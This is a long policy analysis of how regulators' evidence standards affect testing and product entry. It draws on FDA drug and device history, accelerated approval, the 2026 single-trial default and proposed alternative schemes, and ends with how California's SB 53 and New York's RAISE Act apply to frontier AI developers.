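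The 2018 document was a draft, and so is its replacement, according to the notice for FDA's *Early Alzheimer's Disease*. *FDA updates early Alzheimer's drug development guidance to add support for biomarkers* (Craven, 2024) reports that the newer version also supports surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for a benefit patients would notice. Both versions deal more with what a trial should measure than with how strong its results must be. They could reflect changing views about the disease as much as a wish to keep companies testing.

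The fast track in McClellan's model resembles the FDA's Fast Track program less than the shared name suggests. McClellan compares it with that program and with Accelerated Approval, and describes both programs as accepting weaker evidence. But FDA's *SOPP 8216* (2026), a procedure for staff who review biological products such as vaccines, says that a fast track designation "does not change the statutory standards" for approval. The designation gives companies more frequent meetings with reviewers and lets them submit an application in parts. A company that loses it can still win approval, and the procedure doesn't mention a stricter standard as a penalty. Accelerated Approval, which lets a drug onto the market before its benefit is confirmed, is closer to McClellan's model. Even so, FDA's *Expedited Programs for Serious Conditions* (2014), the guidance that McClellan quotes, says that the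 rules behind these programs preserve "appropriate standards for safety and effectiveness."

American law may not allow the FDA to follow McClellan's rule openly. Sachs, Price and Zettler (2024), in *Rethinking Innovation at FDA*, report that the agency has defended several controversial approvals partly on the grounds that the approvals would support future innovation. This surprised some observers, because whether a drug is safe and effective doesn't seem to depend on what its approval would encourage. Xu and colleagues think the FDA already lowers its final standard to encourage testing, without a formal policy, and they recommend that lawmakers explicitly allow regulators to do so.

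## What has happened when regulators raised or lowered the standard?

The best way to measure how much testing a stricter standard produces or prevents would be to hold similar products to different standards at random. Regulators don't do that, so most of the evidence comes from comparing products or countries whose requirements changed with those whose requirements didn't. Researchers can fairly easily count the products that reached the market after a change, but it is much harder to find out whether the missing products were any good or whether the remaining applicants tested more.

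### Fewer new drugs after 1962

The best-known case is the 1962 law that made American drug companies prove their drugs were effective. The economist Sam Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient has never been sold before. They averaged 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, according to a table of his figures reproduced by Stanford University.

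In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman used data from before the 1962 law to predict the number of new drugs from the demand for medicines. His model implied that about 41 new drugs a year would have appeared after 1962 without the law, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the FDA. He attributed the whole difference between the predicted and actual numbers to the law.

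Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman's model left out everything else that might have made drugs harder to develop. Companies may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. The thalidomide disaster may have made companies and doctors more cautious, whatever the law required. Better toxicology may also have led companies to run more safety tests in their own interest.

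These other causes should have affected Britain too, but Britain didn't require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation.

| | 1960–61 | 1962–66 | 1966–70 | 1970–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
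| United Kingdom | 0.408 | 0.232 | 0.144 | 0.061 |

By 1966–70, research productivity had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. If everything other than the American law affected both countries equally, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. Using regressions, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the law multiplied this cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which is more than a third of the total rise over the period.

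Grabowski and colleagues consider their estimate of the American law's effect cautious. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963, and British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so regulation probably caused some of the British decline as well. But the comparison has only two years of British data from before the American law, and the British decline was later nearly as large as the American one. From 1960–61 to 1970–74, productivity fell about eightfold in the United States and nearly sevenfold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that Britain's own 1971 law explains this later decline. Britain may also have gone through the same decline as the United States a few years later for other reasons, in which case the American law mattered less than they estimate.

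Most of the missing drugs were probably effective. Peltzman used the judgments of three groups of medical experts and concluded that less than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law. At that rate, the law could have removed about four ineffective drugs a year, out of the 26 that went missing. The law also does not seem to have removed mainly minor drugs, because new drugs' share of all drug sales fell more than their number did. Between 1957–61 and 1967–71, the number fell by two thirds, while the share fell from 20 to 5.5 percent.

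But experts and buyers before 1962 often had no controlled trials to rely on. When the FDA later reviewed some 3,400 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about three in ten ineffective. Many of these were combinations of older ingredients, so the figure may not apply to new chemical entities. Even if it did, ineffective drugs would make up only about half the shortfall. The law therefore probably prevented a good number of useful drugs, though nobody can identify them.

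The companies that stayed seem to have tested more for each drug they brought to market. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972. In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human testing reached the market, but by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did. Both changes fit the models, in which a stricter standard leads to longer testing and more abandonment. The cost figures don't show how much of the increase was spent on better trials.

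The harm from a missed approval also depends on what patients use instead, so a count of missing drugs leaves out part of it. Mulligan (2021) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that patients waiting for an approved drug often turn to treatments outside the FDA's control, which may be unsafe or useless.

### Medical devices under lighter review

The most detailed modern evidence comes from devices for which the FDA relaxed its requirements. The agency puts each type of device in one of three classes. A Class III device generally needs approval based on clinical evidence. For a Class II device, the company usually only has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For a Class I device, the company generally just registers its facility. In a survey of mostly young companies, the average cost was $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

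In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied device types that the FDA moved down a class on its own initiative. He compared each with similar devices that stayed in the same class and with devices that the FDA moved later. The groups had followed similar trends before the changes.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | up by at least 140% | up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
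| New companies entering | up 600% | up 72% |
| Prices of related procedures | no clear change | down 32% |
| Serious harm to patients | no consistent change, though hospitalizations may have risen | hospitalizations down 61–71% |

The 600 percent increase started from a low base of one new company per device type every ten years. Still, the pattern fits the participation condition, because lighter review brought in the applicants for whom the old process was hardest. After a move to Class II, submissions of new devices rose by about 850 percent among the companies with the least experience of FDA review, compared with 50 percent among the most experienced.

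Many of the projects that strict review had held back appear to have been good. Patents filed after a move to Class II drew two to three times as many citations as before, and investors valued them about twice as highly. One later patent for soft contact lenses, which the FDA moved in 1994, was worth an estimated $930 million. But neither citations nor market value measures benefit to patients, and the safety results for these devices are inconclusive. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to data on how often doctors used them, so he can't say whether any increase in injuries came from worse devices or from wider use.

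The fall in injuries after moves to Class I is more surprising. Rogers attributes it mainly to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given manufacturers of Class II devices some legal protection, which they lost when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most among large companies, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy. Manufacturers had already lost this protection before a later round of deregulation, and safety didn't change after that round. The improvement is therefore not evidence that weaker premarket requirements alone make products safer.

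The study measures patents and submissions, not the amount of testing. Some of the early rise in submissions may have come from products companies had already developed or already sold in Europe. A Class II submission also usually contains less clinical evidence than a Class III one, so the market may have gained many more devices but less clinical evidence in total.

The FDA also chose these devices because it thought it understood their risks. Rogers finds better safety results for older device types. The estimated effect on the share of reports involving serious harm turned favorable at about 30 years on the market for moves to Class II and about 63 years for moves to Class I. The main Class II comparison includes only 12 device types, so the exact ages deserve little weight.

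For newer and riskier devices, strict testing looks better. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), Grennan and Town studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. The European Union allowed new stents onto the market with less evidence than the United States required. Longer trials delay a stent and raise the cost of entry, but they help doctors choose among products whose quality is otherwise uncertain. To weigh these effects, Grennan and Town fitted a model to data on stent use and prices. They estimated that Europe would gain from more testing, and they could not distinguish the American requirements from the best possible policy. Their result depends on modeled estimates of which stents would have entered under other rules, which nobody could observe.

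### Europe raises its requirements for devices

Europe's Medical Device Regulation, which applied from May 2021, required stronger clinical evidence than before and made manufacturers recertify devices they already sold. In a 2022 survey by the industry association MedTech Europe, more than half of the companies planned to cut their product ranges, and they expected to drop about a third of their devices. About half said they were giving Europe lower priority when first launching new devices.

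These figures show what companies said they planned to do while their association was lobbying for relief, not how many devices left the market. In 2023, lawmakers extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. The survey also doesn't distinguish between outdated models that nobody would miss and devices that a few patients badly need. Children's heart specialists have been especially worried about losing devices that few patients need, because they rely on products with tiny markets, such as the balloon catheters used in emergency procedures on newborns.

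Even companies that had the data faced long waits, because Europe had too few of the private bodies that certify devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules, including by ending the five-year limit on certificates and making it easier to certify devices that treat rare conditions. Ending the limit would reduce the cost of keeping a device on the market without necessarily reducing the evidence needed to enter it. The companies that stayed have had to gather more clinical data on some older devices, but the survey doesn't show whether this made up for the evidence lost when others withdrew.

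### When another company gets bad news

Companies also judge how strict a regulator is from its decisions about their competitors. Carpenter, in *Reputation and Firm Project Abandonment in Regulatory Equilibrium*, used data on more than 15,000 drug projects from 1989 to 2003 to study how companies responded when the FDA gave another company bad news. He measured how bad the news was by the fall in that company's share price. The idea is that investors and rivals could not have predicted a sudden fall, so it works somewhat like a random shock to everyone else's expectations.

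When bad news cut a company's share price by 10 percent, other companies became 3 to 4 percent more likely to discontinue a given project in that month and the next. For example, they would drop 103 or 104 projects in a month instead of 100. The effect was larger when the bad news was a request for more data or came from an FDA advisory committee.

Bad news about a drug may also discourage rivals by revealing that the underlying science is weak, whatever they think of the FDA. Carpenter found that when a company unexpectedly abandoned a project itself, others became less likely to drop theirs. This is some evidence against that explanation, although rivals may have seen an opening in the market.

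This study comes closest to measuring abandonment directly, which counts of approved drugs can't do. It doesn't show whether the abandoned drugs were good, and Carpenter says the policy implications depend on that. It also covers only the decision to abandon a drug, so it can't show whether the companies that continued ran larger trials.

### Requirements that take too long or cost too much

A requirement can deter applicants because it takes a long time to meet. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Budish, Roin and Williams studied cancer trials. To show that a drug extends life, a company must wait until enough patients have died, which takes much longer in early-stage cancer. The paper compares a three-year trial in patients whose prostate cancer had spread with an 18-year trial in patients whose prostate cancer had not. A company usually files its patent before such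 trials begin, so a longer trial leaves it less time to sell the drug without competition.

Researchers counted about 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, and about 6,000 for cancers that had not. The difference could reflect greater need among the sickest patients. Blood cancers provide a better test, because the FDA has long accepted evidence such as blood counts in place of survival. For those cancers, companies were much less reluctant to study patients who were likely to live a long time. Allowing a quicker measure of success therefore seems to have led to trials that companies would not otherwise have run.

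At least some of the resulting drugs were very good. The FDA approved the leukemia drug imatinib in 2001 based on blood counts, and Prasad and Makary note that national statistics later showed a dramatic change in deaths. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because of the shortage of long-term research. They assume that the missing research would have been about as productive as the research companies did, so the loss is smaller if many of the missing drugs would have failed.

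Antibiotics are a harder case because companies already had little to gain from approval. A company usually can't give seriously ill patients a placebo, so it tests whether its drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. The trial must rule out that the new drug's cure rate is lower by more than a limit set by the regulator. Around 2001, the FDA moved toward a limit of 10 percentage points in cases where it had earlier accepted 15 or 20. If both drugs cure 80 percent of patients, a trial with a 90 percent chance of success needs about 84 patients per group for a limit of 20 points, 149 for 15 points and 336 for 10 points.

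The FDA had reason to be strict because a finding that two drugs are similar may mean that both worked or that neither did, as the agency's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains. But Shlaes and Moellering warned in *The United States Food and Drug Administration and the End of Antibiotics* (2002) that the larger trials would drive companies away, and several large companies did leave the field around that time.

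Later events suggest that trial requirements were not the main cause. From 2012, Congress and the FDA offered longer protection from competition and allowed smaller trials for some urgently needed antibiotics. Novartis and Sanofi still left the field in 2018. Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic that year and went bankrupt less than a year later. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve and prescribe them for short periods, so even a successful one may earn very little. A company may therefore stay out under any standard that a regulator could reasonably accept. The lost projects probably included good antibiotics, given the need for drugs against resistant bacteria, but the larger trials explain only part of that loss.

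### The FDA asks for fewer trials

The FDA's move to a one-trial default in February 2026 continued an existing trend. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the average number of studies behind each new drug approval fell from 3.41 to 1.39 between 2016 and 2024. In 2016, 59 percent of the approved drugs had three or more trials behind them, and by 2024, 69 percent had only one. These counts don't measure whether more companies applied as a result, because only approved drugs are included. They also don't measure how much evidence each trial contained, and one large trial can be worth more than three small ones.

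Prasad and Makary predicted a "surge in drug development" in response to the FDA's new single-trial default. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) questioned this prediction. According to AJMC, the change matters most for common diseases, because drugs for cancer and rare diseases already tended to win approval on one trial.

The saving for companies may also be less than the cost of a whole trial. Under the FDA's June draft, a company without strong supporting evidence from related trials needs a single trial that is "highly persuasive". That trial should typically enroll a broad range of patients at several sites, measure an outcome such as death or irreversible harm, and be large enough to demonstrate the effect convincingly. Some companies may replace two ordinary trials with one bigger, better trial. The draft allows more uncertainty for severe or rare diseases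 without good treatments, including a p-value threshold above 0.025 in some cases.

Two other recent steps also make the standard depend more on the product. In November 2025, Prasad and Makary outlined an approach for treatments tailored to specific genetic conditions, and the FDA issued draft guidance on it in February 2026. Some of these treatments have so few potential patients that a conventional trial is impossible, so requiring one would produce no evidence.

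The January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials lets companies formally use earlier evidence. Suppose the FDA requires a 98% probability that a drug works. If earlier evidence already puts the probability at 50%, the company needs results 49 times as likely from a working drug as from a useless one. If it starts at 20%, the results must be 196 times as likely. Compared with a single p-value threshold, this favors promising drugs and discourages companies from testing drugs that are unlikely to work. Adusumilli and Vemulapati point out that it remains unclear how a regulator should choose the required probability.

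A one-trial rule is also much weaker if a company can keep running trials until one succeeds. *Characteristics of Trials Preceding FDA Approval of Novel Psychiatric Drugs* reports that the antidepressant gepirone won approval in 2023 with positive results in two of 12 effectiveness trials. A useless drug with a 2.5 percent chance of passing each trial would have a 26 percent chance of passing at least one of 12, and a 3.5 percent chance of passing at least two. Under the June draft, reviewers should therefore consider all relevant trials, including failed ones.

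There is no good evidence yet of how companies have responded. Trials can take years, and the government has made other changes at the same time, including a wider effort to speed up clinical research that began in June (Arnold & Porter). The FDA also has more than 1,000 unfilled jobs after a mass departure of staff in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A change in the total number of new trials would therefore be weak evidence of the one-trial default's effect. Comparing drugs for common diseases with cancer drugs, for which the default changed less in practice, would be more informative.

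Companies also have reason to doubt that the new standard will last. The June guidance is still a draft, and it would not bind the FDA even if finalized. Prasad and Makary, who announced the policy, have both since left their posts, and the agency has only an acting commissioner (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, complained that the way the agency announced the policy "seriously dilutes predictability" (Al-Faruque 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Less than two weeks after the announcement, BioWorld (2026) reported that the FDA had demanded a new trial of uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease. The policy permits such demands, so companies have to consider that risk when deciding whether to invest in a trial.

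Many companies must also satisfy regulators elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only if the results are exceptionally compelling, and in September 2026 its leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. If a company needs a second trial to sell its drug in Europe, it will have to run one even if the FDA doesn't require it.

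## What can a regulator change other than the height of the standard?

A regulator that fears losing applicants can do more than raise or lower its standard. It can approve products earlier and keep collecting evidence, judge a whole test plan by its expected benefit, tie the size of the reward to the strength of the evidence, or pay part of the cost of testing. Applicants could still decline to test under any of these options, but not under a duty to test that applies even to those who never seek approval.

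### Approving earlier and learning afterwards

If the regulator can withdraw a bad product after approving it, a false approval does less harm, and weaker evidence can justify approval. In the earlier example, where approval was final, the public gained $200 million from a good product and lost $800 million from a bad one, so the regulator's break-even belief was 0.8. If evidence collected after approval always exposes a bad product, and the regulator withdraws it after a quarter of the harm has occurred, the loss falls to $200 million and the break-even belief to 0.5. If the evidence comes later, after half the harm has occurred, the break-even belief is 0.67, and after three quarters it is 0.75.

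*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) adds a second phase, after launch, to Henry and Ottaviani's model. In this phase, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, and the product stays on sale until that evidence is bad enough. The paper compares three ways to control the applicant. Under liability, the seller of a bad product pays while it is on the market. Under withdrawal, the regulator can order a product off the market but doesn't control its launch. Under authorization, the regulator controls both launch and withdrawal.

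The best choice depends on how much of a good product's benefit the applicant keeps. Suppose society gains 100 from a good product and loses 300 from a bad one, so a launch is worthwhile for society only if the probability that the product is good is at least 0.75. An applicant that received the full gain and bore the full loss would test and launch exactly as society would want. If it keeps only 40 of the gain but still bears the full loss, it won't launch unless that probability is at least 0.88, and it gives up on good products too early. A court could reduce the penalty so that the applicant loses only 120 on a bad product, which returns its threshold to 0.75. But the applicant's stakes are then only 40 percent of society's, so it spends too little on testing.

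Henry and colleagues prove that liability alone does better than authorization alone when applicants keep most of the benefit, and worse when they keep little. A regulator that can use both should set the approval and withdrawal standards that a planner would choose, and use moderate liability to stop applicants from testing poor products for too long. If most of the benefit goes to other people, applicants test too little even without liability, so the regulator should shield them from lawsuits and set both standards lower than a planner would.

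Withdrawal orders discourage testing less than liability does, because the applicant loses future sales but owes nothing for past ones. But when testing is cheap, an applicant that faces only withdrawal launches on weaker evidence than one that faces liability. This is a reason to give the regulator control over the launch as well as the power to withdraw.

The model also assumes that withdrawing approval costs nothing. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) considers activities that are costly to undo and works out when a regulator should commit not to re-evaluate them. A developer that publishes an AI model's weights for download can't recall the copies, so early approval of such a model would be close to final.

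### Does the follow-up evidence arrive?

Under its accelerated approval program, which began in 1992, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trial fails.

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 accelerated approvals up to 2024. The FDA had converted 54 percent of them to full approval, companies or the agency had withdrawn 13 percent, and 32 percent were still pending. About four in five of the resolved cases ended in full approval, but full approval is limited evidence that a drug benefits patients. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, cite a study of cancer drugs that the FDA first approved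 because they delayed the disease's progression. A third of those that later won full approval had not been shown to improve either survival or quality of life.

Early approval also changes the applicant's incentive to produce evidence. A company normally has to finish its trial before it can sell the drug, but after early approval it is already selling the drug and may have to withdraw it if the trial fails. Suppose a drug has sales of $100 million a year, and the company thinks the confirmatory trial has a 60 percent chance of success. If full approval would bring no extra sales, each year of delay saves the company $40 million in sales on average. With a 90 percent chance of success, it saves only $10 million, so the companies with the most doubtful drugs gain the most from delay.

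Many confirmatory trials have been late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found 104 approvals with unfinished trials in 2022, including some whose trials were not yet due. For 35 of these approvals, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and four were between five and 12 years late. Over four years, the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials. Research reported by HCPLive found that 54 of 100 trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021 were late. The researchers, quoted by RAPS, said that companies faced few consequences for delay.

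Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes a study in which cancer drugs won full approval faster if their confirmatory trials showed a large benefit. This fits the incentive for companies with weaker drugs to delay their trials. But large benefits also take less time to detect, so these companies may not all have been stalling.

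A law Congress passed in late 2022 allows the FDA to require a company to have its confirmatory trial underway before accelerated approval, according to the agency's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). The law also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs and made companies report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA used its power to require a trial in March 2024, when it refused to approve a cancer drug from Regeneron because of problems with enrollment in the confirmatory trials (BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*).

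Companies now start confirmatory trials earlier. Of 11 new drugs that won accelerated approval in 2023, ten had confirmatory trials underway or finished, according to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?*. An early start should help, because patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug without one. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that cancer drugs took an average of three years to go from accelerated to full approval if the trial was already running when they won accelerated approval, and 4.9 years if it began later. Part of that difference is due to the trials' head start.

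Withdrawals have also become faster. Companies have contested only three, of which the two before the reform took 11 and 30 months and the one after it took seven. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite a fall in the average time to withdrawal for cancer drugs, from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. The reform explains only part of this change, because the FDA had begun to act faster before the law passed, and any slow withdrawals of recent drugs may not have happened yet. But Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found in September that many of the studies the FDA had ordered after approving drugs and devices were behind schedule or overdue.

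Requiring companies to start a confirmatory trial before approval means they must pay part of its cost when small companies can least afford it. Stealth BioTherapeutics had a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. It planned to fund the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review that it would receive on approval. A strict rule that the trial start before approval would have made this plan impossible. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients.

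Early approval on weak evidence can also attract worthless products. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) considers a rule, looser than the FDA's usual practice, under which a company runs two trials and wins approval if either succeeds. A worthless drug then passes 4.9 percent of the time. If the trials cost $50 million and approval is worth $10 billion, a company that tests such a drug makes an average profit of $444 million. The threat of withdrawal reduces this expected profit, but to eliminate it the regulator would have to remove the drug after about a tenth of its expected sales.

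### Judging the whole test plan

A p-value threshold limits how often useless products pass, but it says nothing about how much good the test will do. Under the rule that Adusumilli and Vemulapati propose, the regulator estimates that benefit before testing begins. For each result the plan could produce, it works out what the public would gain on average from approval, and counts zero if it would reject the product. It then averages over all the possible results and accepts any plan for which

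E[max(expected benefit of approval given the results, 0)] ≥ *V*₀

where E is the average and *V*₀ is a minimum that is the same for every applicant.

Suppose 30 of 100 drugs work, and the regulator scores one point for each good approval and loses one for each bad one. It requires an expected score of at least 10 per 100 drugs. As before, a working drug has an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation and a useless drug has none, and approval is worth 100 to the applicant. Two of the plans that meet the requirement are:

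| | Larger trial | Smaller trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 98 | 56 |
| Good drugs approved (of 30) | 27 | 20 |
| Bad drugs approved (of 70) | 17 | 10 |
| Regulator's score | 10 | 10 |
| Applicant's profit per drug if a patient costs 0.1 | 34 | 24 |
| Applicant's profit per drug if a patient costs 0.4 | 5 | 8 |

An applicant with a low cost per patient prefers the larger trial, and one with a high cost per patient prefers the smaller. The regulator scores 10 either way, so it doesn't need to know the applicant's costs, and the applicant gains nothing by exaggerating them. A p-value rule would treat the plans differently, since a useless drug passes the larger trial 24 percent of the time and the smaller one 14 percent.

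The 48 percent cut in patient numbers described earlier comes from simulations by Adusumilli and Vemulapati. They set the minimum at the expected benefit of a conventional 300-patient trial and let the applicant stop when the results justified it. The average trial needed about 156 patients, which saves nearly $6 million at $41,000 per patient. If the regulator instead raised the minimum until trials again averaged 300 patients, the public's benefit would rise by only 3.2 percent. Applicants would therefore receive most of the gain, which might bring in some for whom a conventional trial was slightly too expensive. Some of the saving comes from early stopping and not from the new rule, because the conventional trial can't stop early.

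The required evidence also falls as a trial goes on. After about 530 patients, any positive estimate is enough for approval. A small estimate from that many patients means the drug's true effect is probably close to zero, so approving it by mistake would do little harm. The argument is weaker for products that may cause rare but severe harm, because an average effect can hide it.

The rule depends heavily on the starting belief. If the regulator believed 90 of the 100 drugs worked, it would score 80 by approving them all untested, and a plan with no test would meet the requirement. An applicant therefore has a strong incentive to make its product look promising beforehand. Adusumilli and Vemulapati suggest estimating the starting belief from earlier trials of the same drug or similar ones, which is harder for the first drug of its kind. They also assume the applicant and the regulator share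 this belief, so their results don't show how well the rule would deter an applicant that privately knows its product is bad.

### Letting the reward depend on the evidence

Bates and colleagues propose a way to deter applicants with worthless products without setting a single pass mark. Before the trial, the applicant chooses a contract that caps its earnings from the product for each possible trial result. It then pays for the trial and receives a license to earn up to the cap for the result it gets. The regulator offers only contracts under which a worthless product would earn, on average, no more than the trial costs, so an applicant with such a product could not expect to profit.

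Suppose a trial costs $10 million and the full market is worth $1 billion. A worthless product has a 4.5 percent chance of an ordinary success and a 0.5 percent chance of a strong one. A good product has a 40 percent chance of each.

| License | Worthless product: expected profit | Good product: expected profit | Good products that reach the market, if tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion after any success | +$40 million | $790 million | 80% |
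| $1 billion after a strong success only | −$5 million | $390 million | 40% |
| $100 million after an ordinary success, $1 billion after a strong one | −$0.5 million | $430 million | 80%, half of them with the smaller license |

Under the graded license in the last row, only the applicant with the good product would run the trial. A worthless product could expect to earn 0.045 × $100 million + 0.005 × $1 billion, or $9.5 million, which is less than the cost of the trial, while a good one could expect to earn $440 million. Requiring a strong success also keeps the worthless product out, but it rejects every good product with an ordinary success.

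Dividing the permitted earnings by the cost of the trial gives what statisticians call an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is worthless. Here an ordinary success has an e-value of 10 and a strong one has an e-value of 100. Bates and colleagues prove that contracts of this kind, and no others, give the best worst-case result to a regulator that knows nothing about the mix of good and bad products.

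Graded licenses are less useful if the applicant knows exactly how good its product is and runs one trial whose result can take any value. From the full menu, such an applicant would choose a license worth the whole $1 billion if the p-value is below 1 percent and nothing otherwise. The 1 percent cutoff is the ratio of cost to value, which is Tetenov's break-even threshold. If testing proceeds in stages, the applicant does better with a license that grows more gradually with the evidence, because it can stop at any point and keep what it has earned so far.

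Unlike the minimum-benefit rule, this scheme requires the regulator to know what the trial costs. An applicant that convinced the regulator a $10 million trial had cost $50 million would get a license with an earnings cap high enough to make a worthless product profitable. A cap may also keep a good product from some of the people who need it. The FDA doesn't currently limit what companies earn from approved drugs.

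### Paying part of the cost

A regulator can demand more evidence if the evidence costs the applicant less. In the static model with a fixed testing cost, an applicant that gained 100 from approval and paid 40 for a test would accept a standard no stricter than 0.75. That limit is inversely proportional to the cost, so if a public laboratory does some of the testing and reduces the applicant's cost to 32, the limit rises to 0.94. At that standard, all 30 good products still pass, and the number of bad products that pass falls from ten to two. The laboratory spends 800 on 100 products, or 100 for each false approval prevented. This spending is worthwhile if a false approval does more harm than approval is worth to the applicant.

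The effect of a subsidy also depends on which costs it covers. In the earlier example with a stronger and a weaker drug, the applicant with the weaker one wouldn't run a serious trial at a 1 percent threshold even if entry were free. If the public paid half the cost of each patient, that applicant would enroll about 934 patients and expect a profit of 10, and the stronger drug's trial would grow from 322 patients to 398. Together they would enroll more than twice as many patients as they did at the 5 percent threshold without a subsidy, and the public would pay about 67.

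Applicants can also share costs by running a joint trial. Three drugs tested separately, each with 150 patients on the drug and 150 on the existing treatment, need 900 patients. A joint trial with one comparison group needs 600. But if the patients in that group happen to do badly, all three drugs will look better than they are.

Henry and colleagues note that a regulator that could subsidize testing without limit would not need lenient standards. They suggest that research subsidies may help explain why drug approval is strict. In practice, someone has to raise the money for subsidies, companies have to reveal what their inventions cost and are worth, and the people who award the grants may have interests of their own.

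Subsidies also weaken the deterrent effect of trial costs. In the earlier example of a $50 million trial and a $1 billion market, any p-value threshold below 5 percent kept worthless drugs out. If the public pays half the cost, the threshold has to be below 2.5 percent, and if it pays nine tenths, below 0.5 percent. No threshold deters applicants if testing is free to them. A regulator that subsidizes tests may therefore have to tighten its standard to keep out the same bad products as before.

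Artola Velasco and colleagues propose paying the subsidy only after approval, which avoids most of this problem. At a threshold of 2.5 percent, a $25 million grant before the trial would cancel the expected loss from testing a worthless drug. The same sum paid as a refund on approval is worth only about $0.6 million to an applicant with such a drug, because it rarely passes, but $20 million to one whose drug has an 80 percent chance of passing. A refund does much less for a company like Stealth, which needs the money before the trial can begin.

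## What can an AI developer do instead of meeting an evidence requirement?

Unlike a drug company, which earns nothing from a drug it never sells, an AI developer can get a lot of use out of a model it never releases, for example by having it write software or help with research. The developer may also be able to release the model to only a few customers, offer it in another country, or add safeguards and argue that the model's dangerous abilities no longer matter. How easily it can avoid a requirement depends largely on whether the requirement takes effect when training starts, when staff begin to use the model, or when outsiders get access.

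### What developers must show, and when

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model. Both have rules that require or encourage some evidence.

The first American law of this kind was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026. It covers frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and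 the role of outside evaluators. Smaller developers must report only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, a developer could publish alarming results and release the model anyway, unless its own framework ruled that out.

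The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This is the earliest duty in either law, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not safety. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about two days.

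According to law firm DWT's summary *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's regulator, unlike California's, has broad power to write further rules. DWT also warns that both laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration, which has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

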